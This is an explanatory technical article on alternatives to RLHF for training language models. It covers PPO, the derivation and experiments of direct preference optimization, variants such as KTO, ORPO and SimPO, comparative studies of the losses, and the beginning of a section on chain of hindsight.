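# Supervised alternatives to reinforcement learning from human feedback: direct preference optimization, chain of hindsight and self-play fine-tuning

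## How RLHF works and why people looked for supervised replacements

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT, and other large developers adopted it. People compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one, and a second network learns to predict their choices. The language model then generates new answers, and an optimizer adjusts it towards the ones the second network scores highly. This final stage is expensive and hard to get right, so researchers soon proposed replacing it with supervised learning, a simpler method in which a model fits examples it is given, to get the same benefit.

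### From demonstrations to comparisons

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt and the text so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so an answer whose three tokens get 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.18. In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far is a state, the next token is an action, and the model is a policy, a rule that gives each action a probability in each state (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Large Language Model Post-Training*). The policy is therefore the language model, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

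After its first training on web text, a policy continues documents and does not yet answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which such a model may well follow with "What is the capital of Germany?" The first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good example answers and train the model to make those answers more probable. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each token of the example answer, which is about 1.7 for the three-token answer above. Prompt tokens do not count towards the loss, so the model learns to write answers rather than imitate users.

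More data only partly overcomes the limits of SFT. Good demonstrations are expensive, and the people who write them do not always write the best answer. Sharma, in the Stanford lecture *The Post-Training Frontier*, points to a subtler problem, which is that the loss treats every wrong token alike. If the demonstration describes a television series as a fantasy show, "musical" counts as just as wrong as "adventure", though a reader would consider "adventure" a much smaller mistake. Other requests, such as one for a story about a dog and her pet grasshopper, have no right answer. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) observe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians.

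A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. A person asks who the South African president is. One model replies "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change. The person prefers the second answer. They don't have to rate either answer on a scale of one to ten, which helps because such ratings are noisy and differ from rater to rater.

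To get from verdicts to a score, RLHF borrows a statistical model from 1952. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every answer has a hidden reward, and that the chance of preferring one answer to another is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

P(first preferred to second) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two answers have rewards of 1.5 and 0.5, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so people should prefer the first answer 73% of the time. Rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%. Comparisons therefore determine only the differences between rewards, and the derivation of direct preference optimization depends on this.

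The reward model is a separate network that gives an answer a single score. Developers usually make one by taking a language model, removing the layer that predicts tokens and putting in its place a small layer that outputs one number. They then fit it to the preference pairs with the loss

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is about 0.31 if the network scores the chosen answer at 1.5 and the rejected one at 0.5, and about 1.31 if the scores are swapped. Everything up to this point is ordinary supervised learning. The reward model is trained to classify pairs of answers, and the language model doesn't have to generate anything new during that training.

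### The reinforcement learning step

With the reward model in hand, the obvious move is to look for the policy whose answers score highest. Left to itself this goes wrong, because the reward model is reliable only on answers like those it learned from. RLHF therefore maximizes

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The reference policy is a frozen copy of the model, usually the SFT model. The second term, the KL penalty, is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the log of the ratio between the policy's probability of an answer and the reference policy's. If training makes an answer ten times as probable as it was, the log of that ratio is about 2.3. The penalty for that answer is then 0.23 when β is 0.1, which one extra point of reward outweighs, but 2.3 when β is 1, which it does not. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues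 (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

RLHF uses reinforcement learning because its objective averages the score over answers sampled from the policy, and no gradient can pass through the discrete choice of a token. The optimizer therefore cannot backpropagate from the score through the sampled answers to the weights. Policy-gradient methods instead sample answers, score them, and raise or lower the log-probability of each according to its score. Once the weights have changed, the earlier answers no longer represent what the policy would produce, so the method needs new ones.

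Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the algorithm that classically does this work in RLHF. *OPPO* (2025), a paper on making PPO faster, lays out a single step:

1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores them.
3. The reference policy computes its own probabilities for the same answers, which gives the KL penalty.
4. A fourth network, the value model, estimates how much reward to expect, and the difference between the outcome and this estimate (the "advantage") says whether an answer did better or worse than expected.
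5. The optimizer makes the better-than-expected tokens more probable and the others less so, within a limit.

PPO's distinctive feature is its limit on how far each batch can move the policy. The algorithm divides each token's new probability by the one it had when the policy sampled it, and clips this ratio to a narrow band around 1. If the band is 20% either way, then once a good token has become 20% more probable, raising its probability further doesn't improve the objective, so a single lucky batch can't change the policy much. Lambert reports that practitioners commonly take one to four gradient steps on a batch before sampling the next. A run typically repeats this cycle hundreds of times.

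RLHF keeps four models in memory: the policy, reference policy, reward model and value model. *RPEG* (2026) divides a step into six operations (one of generation, three of scoring and two of training), with only the policy and value model changing.

The best-known demonstration that RLHF is worth the effort is OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 with SFT, a reward model and PPO, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. OpenAI's labelers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, the kind of gain that any replacement for RLHF has to keep.

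### The complaints

The first reason to look for replacements is the memory and computing time that RLHF requires. The value model and the reference policy are usually as large as the policy, so memory approaches four times the policy's size, according to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), and above about 7 billion parameters developers often have to split the models across many processors. Generating answers is also slow, and because they vary in length, part of the hardware sits idle until the longest answer in each batch is finished. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular later algorithm, avoids some of these problems by removing the value model. It samples several answers to each prompt and uses their average score as the baseline, so it still has to generate answers during training.

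RLHF training can also be unstable. A policy gradient computed from a modest number of random samples is noisy, and the value model meant to reduce that noise is itself hard to train. Liu and colleagues note that tuning the KL penalty can materially change how the final model behaves. Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly released model that someone else had trained with PPO on Anthropic's dialogue data, and found no prompt or sampling temperature at which it beat an untuned base model of 2.8 billion parameters. One poor checkpoint is weak evidence about PPO in expert hands, and these researchers were proposing a rival method. But the result does suggest how a run could fail outside the few laboratories that knew how to make PPO work.

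The deepest complaint concerns the reward model, because better engineering of PPO does not touch it. The policy maximizes a learned stand-in for human judgment, and a strong optimizer will find the places where the stand-in is wrong. Gao and colleagues measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let one fixed "gold" reward model play the part of the human judges, trained smaller proxy reward models on its verdicts, optimized policies against the proxies, and watched the gold score. It first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the curve under reinforcement learning fitted

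gold reward = d (a − b log d)

where a and b depend on such things as the size of the proxy and the amount of its data. The curve peaks where log d equals a/b − 1, and every step of "improvement" past that point makes the answers worse.

They also found that the KL penalty helped less than its role in the objective would suggest. In their experiments, it could limit how far the policy moved from its starting point, and it let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given distance, but it produced no measurable gain in gold score at that distance. These results alone are not a good reason to abandon the reward model, because *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later work found the same rise and fall in methods that have no separate reward model.

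### The simple alternatives

One should check whether a simple supervised method can match RLHF before considering more sophisticated ones. Rafailov and colleagues tested three simple baselines, versions of which recur throughout this literature.

The crudest supervised alternative, called Preferred-FT, is SFT on the chosen answers only. It discards the rejected answers, along with any information they might hold about what to avoid. On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, it did not significantly improve on the SFT model it started from.

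Unlikelihood training uses both answers in the pair, raising the probability of the chosen one and lowering that of the rejected one, with a coefficient between 0 and 1 on the lowering term. As the probability of a rejected answer approaches zero, its negative log grows without bound, so the optimizer can keep improving the objective by further suppressing an answer the model had already stopped giving, regardless of the effect on the rest of the model's language. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive objective of this sort can make a model degenerate, and much of the design of direct preference optimization is meant to prevent that failure.

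Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model without changing the policy's weights. The SFT model writes N answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the top one. This is a strong baseline, and it helps with diagnosis because it tests the reward model without the difficulties of PPO. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the benefit levelled off at about 128 answers, and Rafailov and colleagues used best-of-128 performance as a rough estimate of what good PPO would achieve. At that setting, the model has to write 128 answers for every one it delivers. The method is also still vulnerable to the reward model's errors. Gao and colleagues found that gold scores fell behind proxy scores under best-of-N much as they did under reinforcement learning.

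### What counts as supervised

Here, a method is supervised if each update minimizes a loss on existing text, without sampling answers to maximize their reward. SFT, Preferred-FT and unlikelihood training are supervised by this definition, but PPO is not. Training can also be offline, on a fixed set of answers, or online, on answers sampled from the current model during training.

The two distinctions mostly line up, but some methods fall between the categories. A developer can sample answers from the model, have them labelled, train on them with a supervised loss, and then sample again from the improved model. Each update is supervised, but the whole procedure resembles reinforcement learning. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) accordingly lists repeated rounds of direct preference optimization under online methods,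 along with several methods that do little more than fine-tune on a model's own best-scoring answers. PPO also reuses each batch of answers for a few gradient steps, so the methods differ in how out of date their answers become, from a few steps in PPO to an entire training run in purely offline methods.

Three proposals fall at different points along that range. Direct preference optimization (DPO) keeps RLHF's objective and preference pairs but trains the policy directly with a classification loss. Chain of hindsight (CoH) puts the feedback into words, trains the model on answers interleaved with it, and then prompts the model for the kind of answer that was praised. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) uses no preference labels and, in each round, trains the model to prefer human demonstrations to answers sampled from its previous version. The opposing view is that a reward model and fresh samples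 are worth the extra work. Lambert writes that, despite the simplicity of the alternatives, methods based on reinforcement learning "continue to win out".

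## Treating preference learning as classification: direct preference optimization

RLHF fits a reward model by ordinary classification, but most of the work lies in using that model to train a policy. In "Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" (2023), Rafailov and colleagues argued that this second step is unnecessary. The RLHF objective has an exact solution that gives one best policy for every reward function. One can therefore write the reward in terms of the policy and substitute that expression into the loss that would otherwise train the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimizes the resulting loss, which trains the language model itself by supervised learning on a fixed set of preference pairs.

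### From the RLHF objective to a loss on pairs

Let x be a prompt, y an answer, r(x, y) the answer's reward, π the policy in training and π_ref the reference policy. For each prompt, RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

where E is the average over the answers that π produces. This is the reward minus the KL penalty, written inside one average. Dividing by −β turns the maximization into a minimization, and because r/β is the log of exp(r/β), the two terms merge into a single logarithm:

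E[ log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ) ]

This is almost a KL divergence between π and the expression in the denominator. It falls short only because the denominators, added up over all possible answers, do not make 1. Their sum is the partition function:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Dividing by it gives a proper probability distribution, π*:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

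The quantity to minimize is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise. The optimal policy is therefore π*.

The optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the reference policy times the exponential of its reward divided by β. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, with reference probabilities of 80% and 20% and rewards of 0 and 1. If β is 1, the products are 0.8 and 0.54, and dividing each by their sum, 1.34, gives A about 60% and B about 40%. If β is 0.1, B's exponential is e^10, or about 22,000, and B gets more than 99.9% of the probability.

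This formula was not new. Rafailov and colleagues took it from earlier reinforcement learning research, some of it from 2007. Nor can anyone use it directly on a language model, because Z(x) runs over every possible answer, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^47 answers of just ten tokens. What they did was solve it for the reward. Taking logs and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

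The intractable term is still there, but the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a preference pair respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and it cancels:

P(chosen preferred) = σ( β log( π*(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ) − β log( π*(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ) )

The two-answer example shows the cancellation. With β = 1, β log(π*/π_ref) is −0.30 for A and 0.70 for B. Neither value equals the true reward, but they differ by exactly 1, as the true rewards do.

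The last step puts the policy in training in the place of the unknown π*, and looks for the weights that make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is

−log σ( β log( π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ) − β log( π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ) )

Each of the two terms inside σ is an implicit reward, equal to β times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability of an answer to the reference policy's. The loss is the same one that trains the reward model in RLHF, with implicit rewards in place of the reward model's scores. Rafailov and colleagues also derived a version for rankings of more than two answers, using the Plackett-Luce model, which generalizes Bradley-Terry.

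During training, the policy and the reference policy each compute the log-probabilities of both answers in a pair, and a standard optimizer lowers the loss. The policy doesn't generate any text, and the developer needs neither a value model nor a separate reward model. The loss takes about ten lines of code. In most experiments, Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 and used batches of 64 with a learning rate of one millionth, but they raised β to 0.5 for summarization.

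Ideally, the answers that people compare for direct preference optimization come from the reference policy itself. Developers who reuse a public dataset often don't have the model that wrote its answers. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the chosen answers and use the result as the reference policy. This reduces the mismatch between the reference policy and the data but doesn't remove it.

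### Why the substitution loses no generality

The main theorem of the DPO paper shows that a reward of the form β log(π/π_ref) can express the same preferences as a separate reward model, even though a separate model can output any number.

Two reward functions are equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. For example, one might give every answer to a cooking question five more points than the other does. The difference in reward between any two answers is the same under both functions, so both predict the same preferences. They also have the same optimal policy, because the extra points multiply every exponential for that prompt by the same factor, which cancels when we divide by Z(x).

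By Theorem 1, every class of equivalent reward functions contains one of the form β log(π/π_ref), as long as the reference policy gives every answer a probability above zero. The proof is to subtract β log Z(x) from an arbitrary reward function r. The amount subtracted depends only on the prompt, so the new function is equivalent to r, and by the rearranged formula above it equals β log(π*/π_ref), where π* is the optimal policy for r.

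Each class contains exactly one such function. If two policies gave equivalent implicit rewards, their probabilities would differ only by a factor that depends on the prompt. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so the factor must be 1 and the policies are the same. A separate reward model has an extra degree of freedom for every prompt, which DPO removes by requiring the implied probabilities to sum to 1.

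The theorem concerns which rewards a policy can represent. Further conditions are needed for training on a finite set of preference pairs to produce the policy that RLHF would have found.

Rafailov and colleagues also used this algebra to explain why PPO can be unstable. The term β log Z(x) measures how well the reference policy is expected to do on a given prompt. Subtracting it from the reward doesn't change the best policy, but without the subtraction, PPO's sampled gradient estimates can vary widely. Developers who use PPO either train a value model to estimate the term or subtract the reward of a single human-written answer as a rough estimate. DPO subtracts one implicit reward from the other, which cancels the term exactly.

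### What a gradient step does

The gradient of the DPO loss for one pair is

−β × σ( implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of chosen ) × [ ∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected) ]

where ∇ marks the direction in which the model's weights would have to change to increase a quantity fastest. The optimizer moves against the gradient, so each step pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected one's down. The σ factor is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how hard it pushes. When the implicit rewards rank the pair the wrong way round by a wide margin, the weight is near 1. When they already rank it correctly by a wide margin, the weight is near 0 and the pair has almost no further influence. At the start of training the policy and the reference policy are identical, all implicit rewards are zero, and every pair has a weight of 0.5.

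The reference policy appears in this gradient only inside the weight. Without the weight, the bracket is what unlikelihood training uses when its coefficient is 1, so all of DPO's protection against the runaway suppression of rejected answers comes from the weight. When Rafailov and colleagues gave a model trained by unlikelihood a Reddit post about a girl who hadn't replied to messages, its summary was the word "girl" followed by "when", over and over. They left the method out of their summarization and dialogue comparisons because its outputs were so poor.

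A worked example shows both what the loss rewards and what it ignores. Let β be 0.1, and take one pair before and after some training:

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference policy | −40 | −38 |
| Log-probability under the trained policy | −42 | −45 |
| Change | −2 | −7 |
| Implicit reward | −0.2 | −0.7 |

The scaled margin, which is the difference between the two implicit rewards, has risen from 0 before training to 0.5. The loss has therefore fallen from −log σ(0) = 0.693 to −log σ(0.5) = 0.474, and the gradient weight from 0.5 to 0.378. The reference policy was about seven times as likely to write the rejected answer as the chosen one, whereas the trained policy is about twenty times as likely to write the chosen one.

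Yet both answers have become less likely. The chosen answer has about a seventh of its original probability, and the rejected one about a thousandth. The loss depends only on the gap, so it would be the same if the chosen answer had risen to −38 and the rejected one had fallen to −41. The probability they lost has gone to answers that nobody compared, and nothing in the loss determines whether those are any good. Researchers call this likelihood displacement, and it also happens in real training runs.

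The example also shows that a small β lets the policy move far from the reference policy. A margin of 0.5 corresponds to a predicted 62% chance that people prefer the chosen answer. If they actually prefer it 73% of the time, which is still a fairly mild preference, the margin that fits is 1. With β at 0.1, the gap between the two log-ratios must then reach 10, so the odds between the two answers must shift by a factor of about 22,000 from their value under the reference policy.

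### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks but knew the true reward in only one, in which GPT-2-large had to continue the opening words of IMDb film reviews in a positive tone. They used an existing sentiment classifier in place of a human judge. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, giving six pairs per opening, and labelled every pair by the classifier's scores. They then did 22 training runs with DPO, PPO and simpler methods, varying how far each method let the policy move from the reference policy. Every 100 steps, they recorded the average true reward and the KL divergence from the reference policy.

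DPO obtained the highest reward at every level of divergence, even compared with versions of PPO that received the classifier's true scores instead of a learned reward model's. DPO and PPO pursue the same objective, and a perfect optimizer would reach the same frontier with either, so PPO's shortfall with the true reward must come from the optimization. The evidence covers two implementations of PPO, one off the shelf and one that the researchers had tuned further, on an easy task with a small model.

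For summarization, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, and used GPT-4 to compare the model's summaries with human-written ones. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time, and PPO's won 57% at its best setting. DPO's performance also dropped less when they raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. At high temperatures, PPO could perform as poorly as the original GPT-J.

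Because a language model had judged the four-point lead, Rafailov and colleagues also checked it with people. In direct comparisons, human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. With 272 responses, sampling error alone is about six points either way, so this supports a modest lead. GPT-4's preference in the same comparison depended on the wording of the prompt. It favoured DPO 54% of the time when the prompt specified a concise summary, but only 47% of the time when it was asked simply which summary covered the important points better. The researchers used the concise wording for their main results because they found that it tracked human judgments more closely. They noted that with the other wording, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

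The models trained on Reddit posts then summarized news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, to test how well the training transferred. DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time, and PPO's did so 26% of the time. At a slightly higher temperature, the figures were 31% and 23%. Both models lost most of these comparisons, but DPO kept its lead on unfamiliar material, even though PPO had also trained on additional Reddit prompts without labels.

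The third task was dialogue, with Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations and Pythia-2.8B as the base model. GPT-4 compared each model's reply with the reply that people had chosen in the dataset. Among the methods that needed little enough computation to be practical, only DPO improved on the chosen replies, and it did about as well as best-of-128 sampling or better. Best-of-128 stood in for PPO because the public PPO model had failed to beat the untuned Pythia-2.8B, so this task did not compare DPO with PPO directly.

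One of the sample dialogues shows the risk of relying on GPT-4 as the judge. A user asks for help with an essay on the Civil Rights Movement. The DPO model replies with a long passage that wrongly describes African Americans as "then the dominant racial and ethnic group in the United States", while the reply from the dataset asks what the user wants to focus on. GPT-4 picked the DPO model's reply because its information was more detailed.

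The experiments gave good evidence that DPO could match PPO in models of up to 6 billion parameters, with hardly any tuning of β. Rafailov and colleagues left open whether this would hold for much larger models. They also noticed that performance on dialogue fell slightly late in training, and wondered whether DPO was over-optimizing its implicit reward, as RLHF over-optimizes a reward model. Later comparisons with PPO have had more mixed results.

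### Variants that change the data or drop the reference policy

DPO was easy to implement and modify, and researchers soon proposed dozens of new losses. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by the data they use, how training proceeds (offline or online, for example), how they constrain the policy, and which property of the model they are meant to correct, such as a bias towards long answers. One well-known variant, IPO, replaces the logistic loss with a squared one so that the margin has a fixed target. The four other variants described next change what a developer has to collect or keep in memory.

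**KTO** removes the need for pairs. A company with a chatbot gets plenty of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks but few direct comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, devised a loss for this kind of feedback. They started from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point and feel losses more strongly. In KTO, the outcome is the log-ratio between the policy's and the reference policy's probability of an answer, and the reference point z is the current KL divergence between the two policies. The losses are

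desirable answer: λ_D × ( 1 − σ( β (log-ratio − z) ) )

undesirable answer: λ_U × ( 1 − σ( β (z − log-ratio) ) )

where λ_D and λ_U set how much each kind of label counts. A desirable answer has to gain more probability than the policy's answers have gained on average, so the policy can't satisfy the loss merely by drifting away from the reference policy.

In DPO, a pair's weight in the gradient approaches 1 as the policy ranks the pair more wrongly. KTO's gradient is largest near the reference point and fades in both directions, so an example that the policy gets badly wrong has little influence. This limits the harm from mislabeled examples, but it also means the policy learns little from examples that are correctly labeled but difficult.

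Ethayarajh and colleagues split preference pairs into separate good and bad examples and found that KTO matched or exceeded DPO on models from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, even though the split discards which answer beat which. KTO still matched DPO after they removed up to 90% of the desirable examples. When the pretrained model was good enough, KTO also worked without a preceding SFT stage, which DPO needed for its best results. They also ran an offline version of PPO with a reward of +1 for every chosen answer and −1 for every rejected one. It performed as well as DPO on every model they tried except the largest, which had 30 billion parameters. Results like this suggest that the benefit comes more from the form of the loss than from careful estimates of reward.

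**ORPO** removes both the reference policy and the separate SFT stage. *ORPO* (2024), by Hong, Lee and Thorne, adds a preference term to the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer:

SFT loss + λ × ( −log σ( log( odds(chosen) / odds(rejected) ) ) )

The odds of an answer are p/(1 − p), where p is usually a per-token average because the probability of a whole answer is tiny. If the averages are 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.2 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.25, their ratio is 4, and the preference term is −log 0.8, or 0.22. A developer can apply this loss directly to a pretrained model, with only that model in memory. The SFT term restrains the policy by pulling it towards the chosen answers, as the reference policy restrains it in DPO.

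**SimPO**, which Meng, Xia and Chen proposed in 2024, also dispenses with the reference policy. Its reward is the answer's average log-probability per token, and the chosen answer has to win by a target margin γ:

−log σ( (β / length of chosen) × log π(chosen) − (β / length of rejected) × log π(rejected) − γ )

Dividing by length can reverse the order of two answers. In the worked example, the trained policy gave the chosen answer a log-probability of −42 and the rejected one −45. If the chosen answer has 30 tokens and the rejected one 50, the averages per token are −1.4 and −0.9. DPO's margin for this pair is positive, but SimPO's measure ranks the rejected answer higher. SimPO's measure is also closer to how a model generates text, since a model picks one token at a time without using the reference policy.

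The drawback of saving this memory is that only β and γ now limit how far the policy drifts. In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, Najafi and Fyshe (2025) trained models from 135 million to 8 billion parameters at several values of β and found that both SimPO and DPO were more sensitive to β than their own new method.

**DPO with ties** trains on comparisons that developers usually discard, those in which the two answers are judged about equally good. The Bradley-Terry model assigns no probability to a tie, so the developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs with similar answers, and those of Qwen2 sampled several answers and kept only the best and the worst. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaces Bradley-Terry with either of two models from the 1960s and 1970s that assign some probability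 to a tie. In Rao and Kupper's model, the chance of a win is σ(margin − α), and the chance of a tie is one minus the two answers' chances of winning. With α at log 3, two equally good answers tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. The loss pushes the margin up for a pair labelled as a win, as in DPO, and pulls it towards zero for a tie.

Chen and colleagues tested this on translation with a 7-billion-parameter model and on Reddit summaries with Pythia-2.8B. When they added near-ties to the training data of ordinary DPO, with one answer labelled the winner, quality fell at almost every distance from the reference policy. Training the two new versions on the same pairs, now labelled as ties, did not cause that loss. In all cases the ties kept the policy closer to the reference policy. This is expected from the mathematics of DPO, because the ideal margin is zero for a pair that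 people would split evenly, and the margin is zero when the policy keeps the same odds between the two answers as the reference policy.

| Method | Data it needs | Keeps a reference policy? | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Preference pairs | Yes | The starting point for the rest |
| KTO | Single answers labelled good or bad | Yes | Scores each answer against a reference point instead of a rival answer |
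| ORPO | Preference pairs | No | Merges SFT and preference learning into one stage and compares odds |
| SimPO | Preference pairs | No | Uses the average log-probability per token and a target margin |
| DPO with ties | Pairs labelled as a win or a tie | Yes | Replaces Bradley-Terry with a model that allows ties |

### How much the choice of loss matters

Papers that introduce new losses nearly always report that their losses beat DPO, but each paper uses its own base model, data and tuning. When two later studies tested many losses in the same pipeline, much of the reported advantage disappeared.

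Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared eight losses, including DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, and tuned the learning rate and β separately for each. On Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the SFT model won 35.6% of comparisons with the reference summaries. Preference training with any of the eight losses raised this by more than 50 percentage points, to between 87.2% and 92.6%, while the best and worst losses differed by only about five points.

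The differences were larger with an 8-billion-parameter model on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests with a language model as judge. The SFT model scored 2.6%. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO scored between 19.0% and 21.5%, and the other four losses between 13.5% and 17.3%. The higher-scoring losses depend only on the gap between the two answers' scores, while the other four push each answer's score towards its own target. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that losses with separate targets keep adjusting the scores of pairs that the model already ranks correctly, which uses up capacity needed for harder pairs. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model showed the same division. KTO also scores answers one at a time, but it was not among the eight losses tested, so the result is at most a hint about how it would perform on paired data.

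The study also weakens the case for single-stage training, ORPO's main selling point. In its original form, ORPO scored 8.4% on ArenaHard. Running SFT first and then applying only the preference term raised this to 15.3%, close to the 17.5% that DPO reached on the same data. In another experiment, just 5–10% of the SFT data was enough for every method to reach at least 95% of the score it got with all of the data.

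In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) compared 20 losses, including DPO, on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, running each with five random seeds. The task was GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems, and the preference pairs came from the model's own attempts. DPO scored 49.8%, and none of the other 19 losses did significantly better after correction for the number of tests. SimPO did significantly worse, at 38.2%. But on a 7-billion-parameter model, SimPO scored highest, at 85.8%, ahead of DPO at 83.9% and KTO at 80.2%.

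Li concludes that the choice of loss makes a difference of about one percentage point, compared with about 50 for model size. The evidence for such a small effect is weak. ORPO's four-point lead over DPO was not significant in the corrected test, so an experiment of this size could not have reliably detected a one-point difference. Li also found a bug that had kept the training data in the same order across seeds, but the ranking of the five main methods did not change in a rerun with the bug fixed.

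SimPO's poor result is probably due partly to its settings. Li used a β of 0.1 and a target margin of 0.5, so the average log-probability per token must be 5 higher in the chosen answer than in the rejected one to meet the target. That makes a typical token about 150 times as probable. Ordinary text has no such gap, so the gradient weight hardly changes during training, and SimPO loses the mechanism that restrains DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues, who tuned β, found SimPO among the best methods. SimPO's success in Li's larger model seems to be due in large part to formatting. Its answers nearly always followed the format that the automatic marker required, while the SFT model lost almost four points on answers that were right but badly formatted. On other benchmarks, including a harder set of mathematics problems, the methods that Li compared at 1.5 billion parameters scored within about half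 a point of one another.

Based on the two studies, a developer with ordinary preference pairs has little reason to use anything other than well-tuned DPO. The better reasons for choosing a variant are practical, such as having only thumbs-up data or too little memory for a reference policy.

Changing the data can have a far greater effect. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) retested the transfer from Reddit posts to news articles with models of 7 billion and 8 billion parameters. After plain SFT on Reddit summaries, a Llama model's news summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time. Trained with the same loss on a larger model's summaries of news articles, it won 83% of the time, the highest score of any method tested on that task. The judge was another language model, which may favour machine-written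 prose. Models trained on such synthetic data also gave much less varied answers.

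## Turning feedback into text: chain of hindsight

The only information DPO takes from a comparison is which answer won. The person who made the comparison usually knew more, for instance that one summary left out the ending and the other got a name wrong. In *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023) argued that the standard methods waste much of what people could teach a model. SFT on the chosen answers discards the rejected ones, and RLHF reduces every judgment to a single score.

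If a language model can follow an instruction in its prompt, a developer can put feedback there too. Chain of hindsight (CoH) therefore combines answers and the verdicts on them into a single text and fine-tunes the model on it with the ordinary next-token loss.

The argument about wasted information has remained in use longer than chain of hindsight itself. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models that learn to program. A program that crashes earns a reward of zero, even when the error message shows which line divided by zero.

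### Relabelling failures as successes

The "hindsight" in the name comes from robotics. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) give the example of a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learns little from this except that the shot failed. But the shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so it shows how to hit a target there. Hindsight experience replay stores each attempt twice, once with the original goal and once with the result the robot reached as the goal, and trains on both.

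"Hindsight Experience Replay" showed the effect of relabelling attempts on a toy problem in which an agent has to turn one string of bits into another by flipping one bit at a time. The reward is −1 at every step until the strings match. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible strings, so an untrained agent practically never reaches the target, and every attempt gets the same low reward. A standard algorithm could solve the problem only up to 13 bits, but with relabelled attempts it could solve it up to 50.

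Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, applied the idea to language models by treating the instruction as the goal. In their method, hindsight instruction relabeling, the model answers reasoning questions and a script checks the answers. The script then rewrites each instruction to fit the model's answer, so a wrong answer becomes a correct response to a request for a wrong answer. The model trains on the rewritten examples with a supervised loss and two extra terms. One makes an answer less probable under instructions it does not fit, and the other keeps the model's outputs varied. The cycle then repeats.

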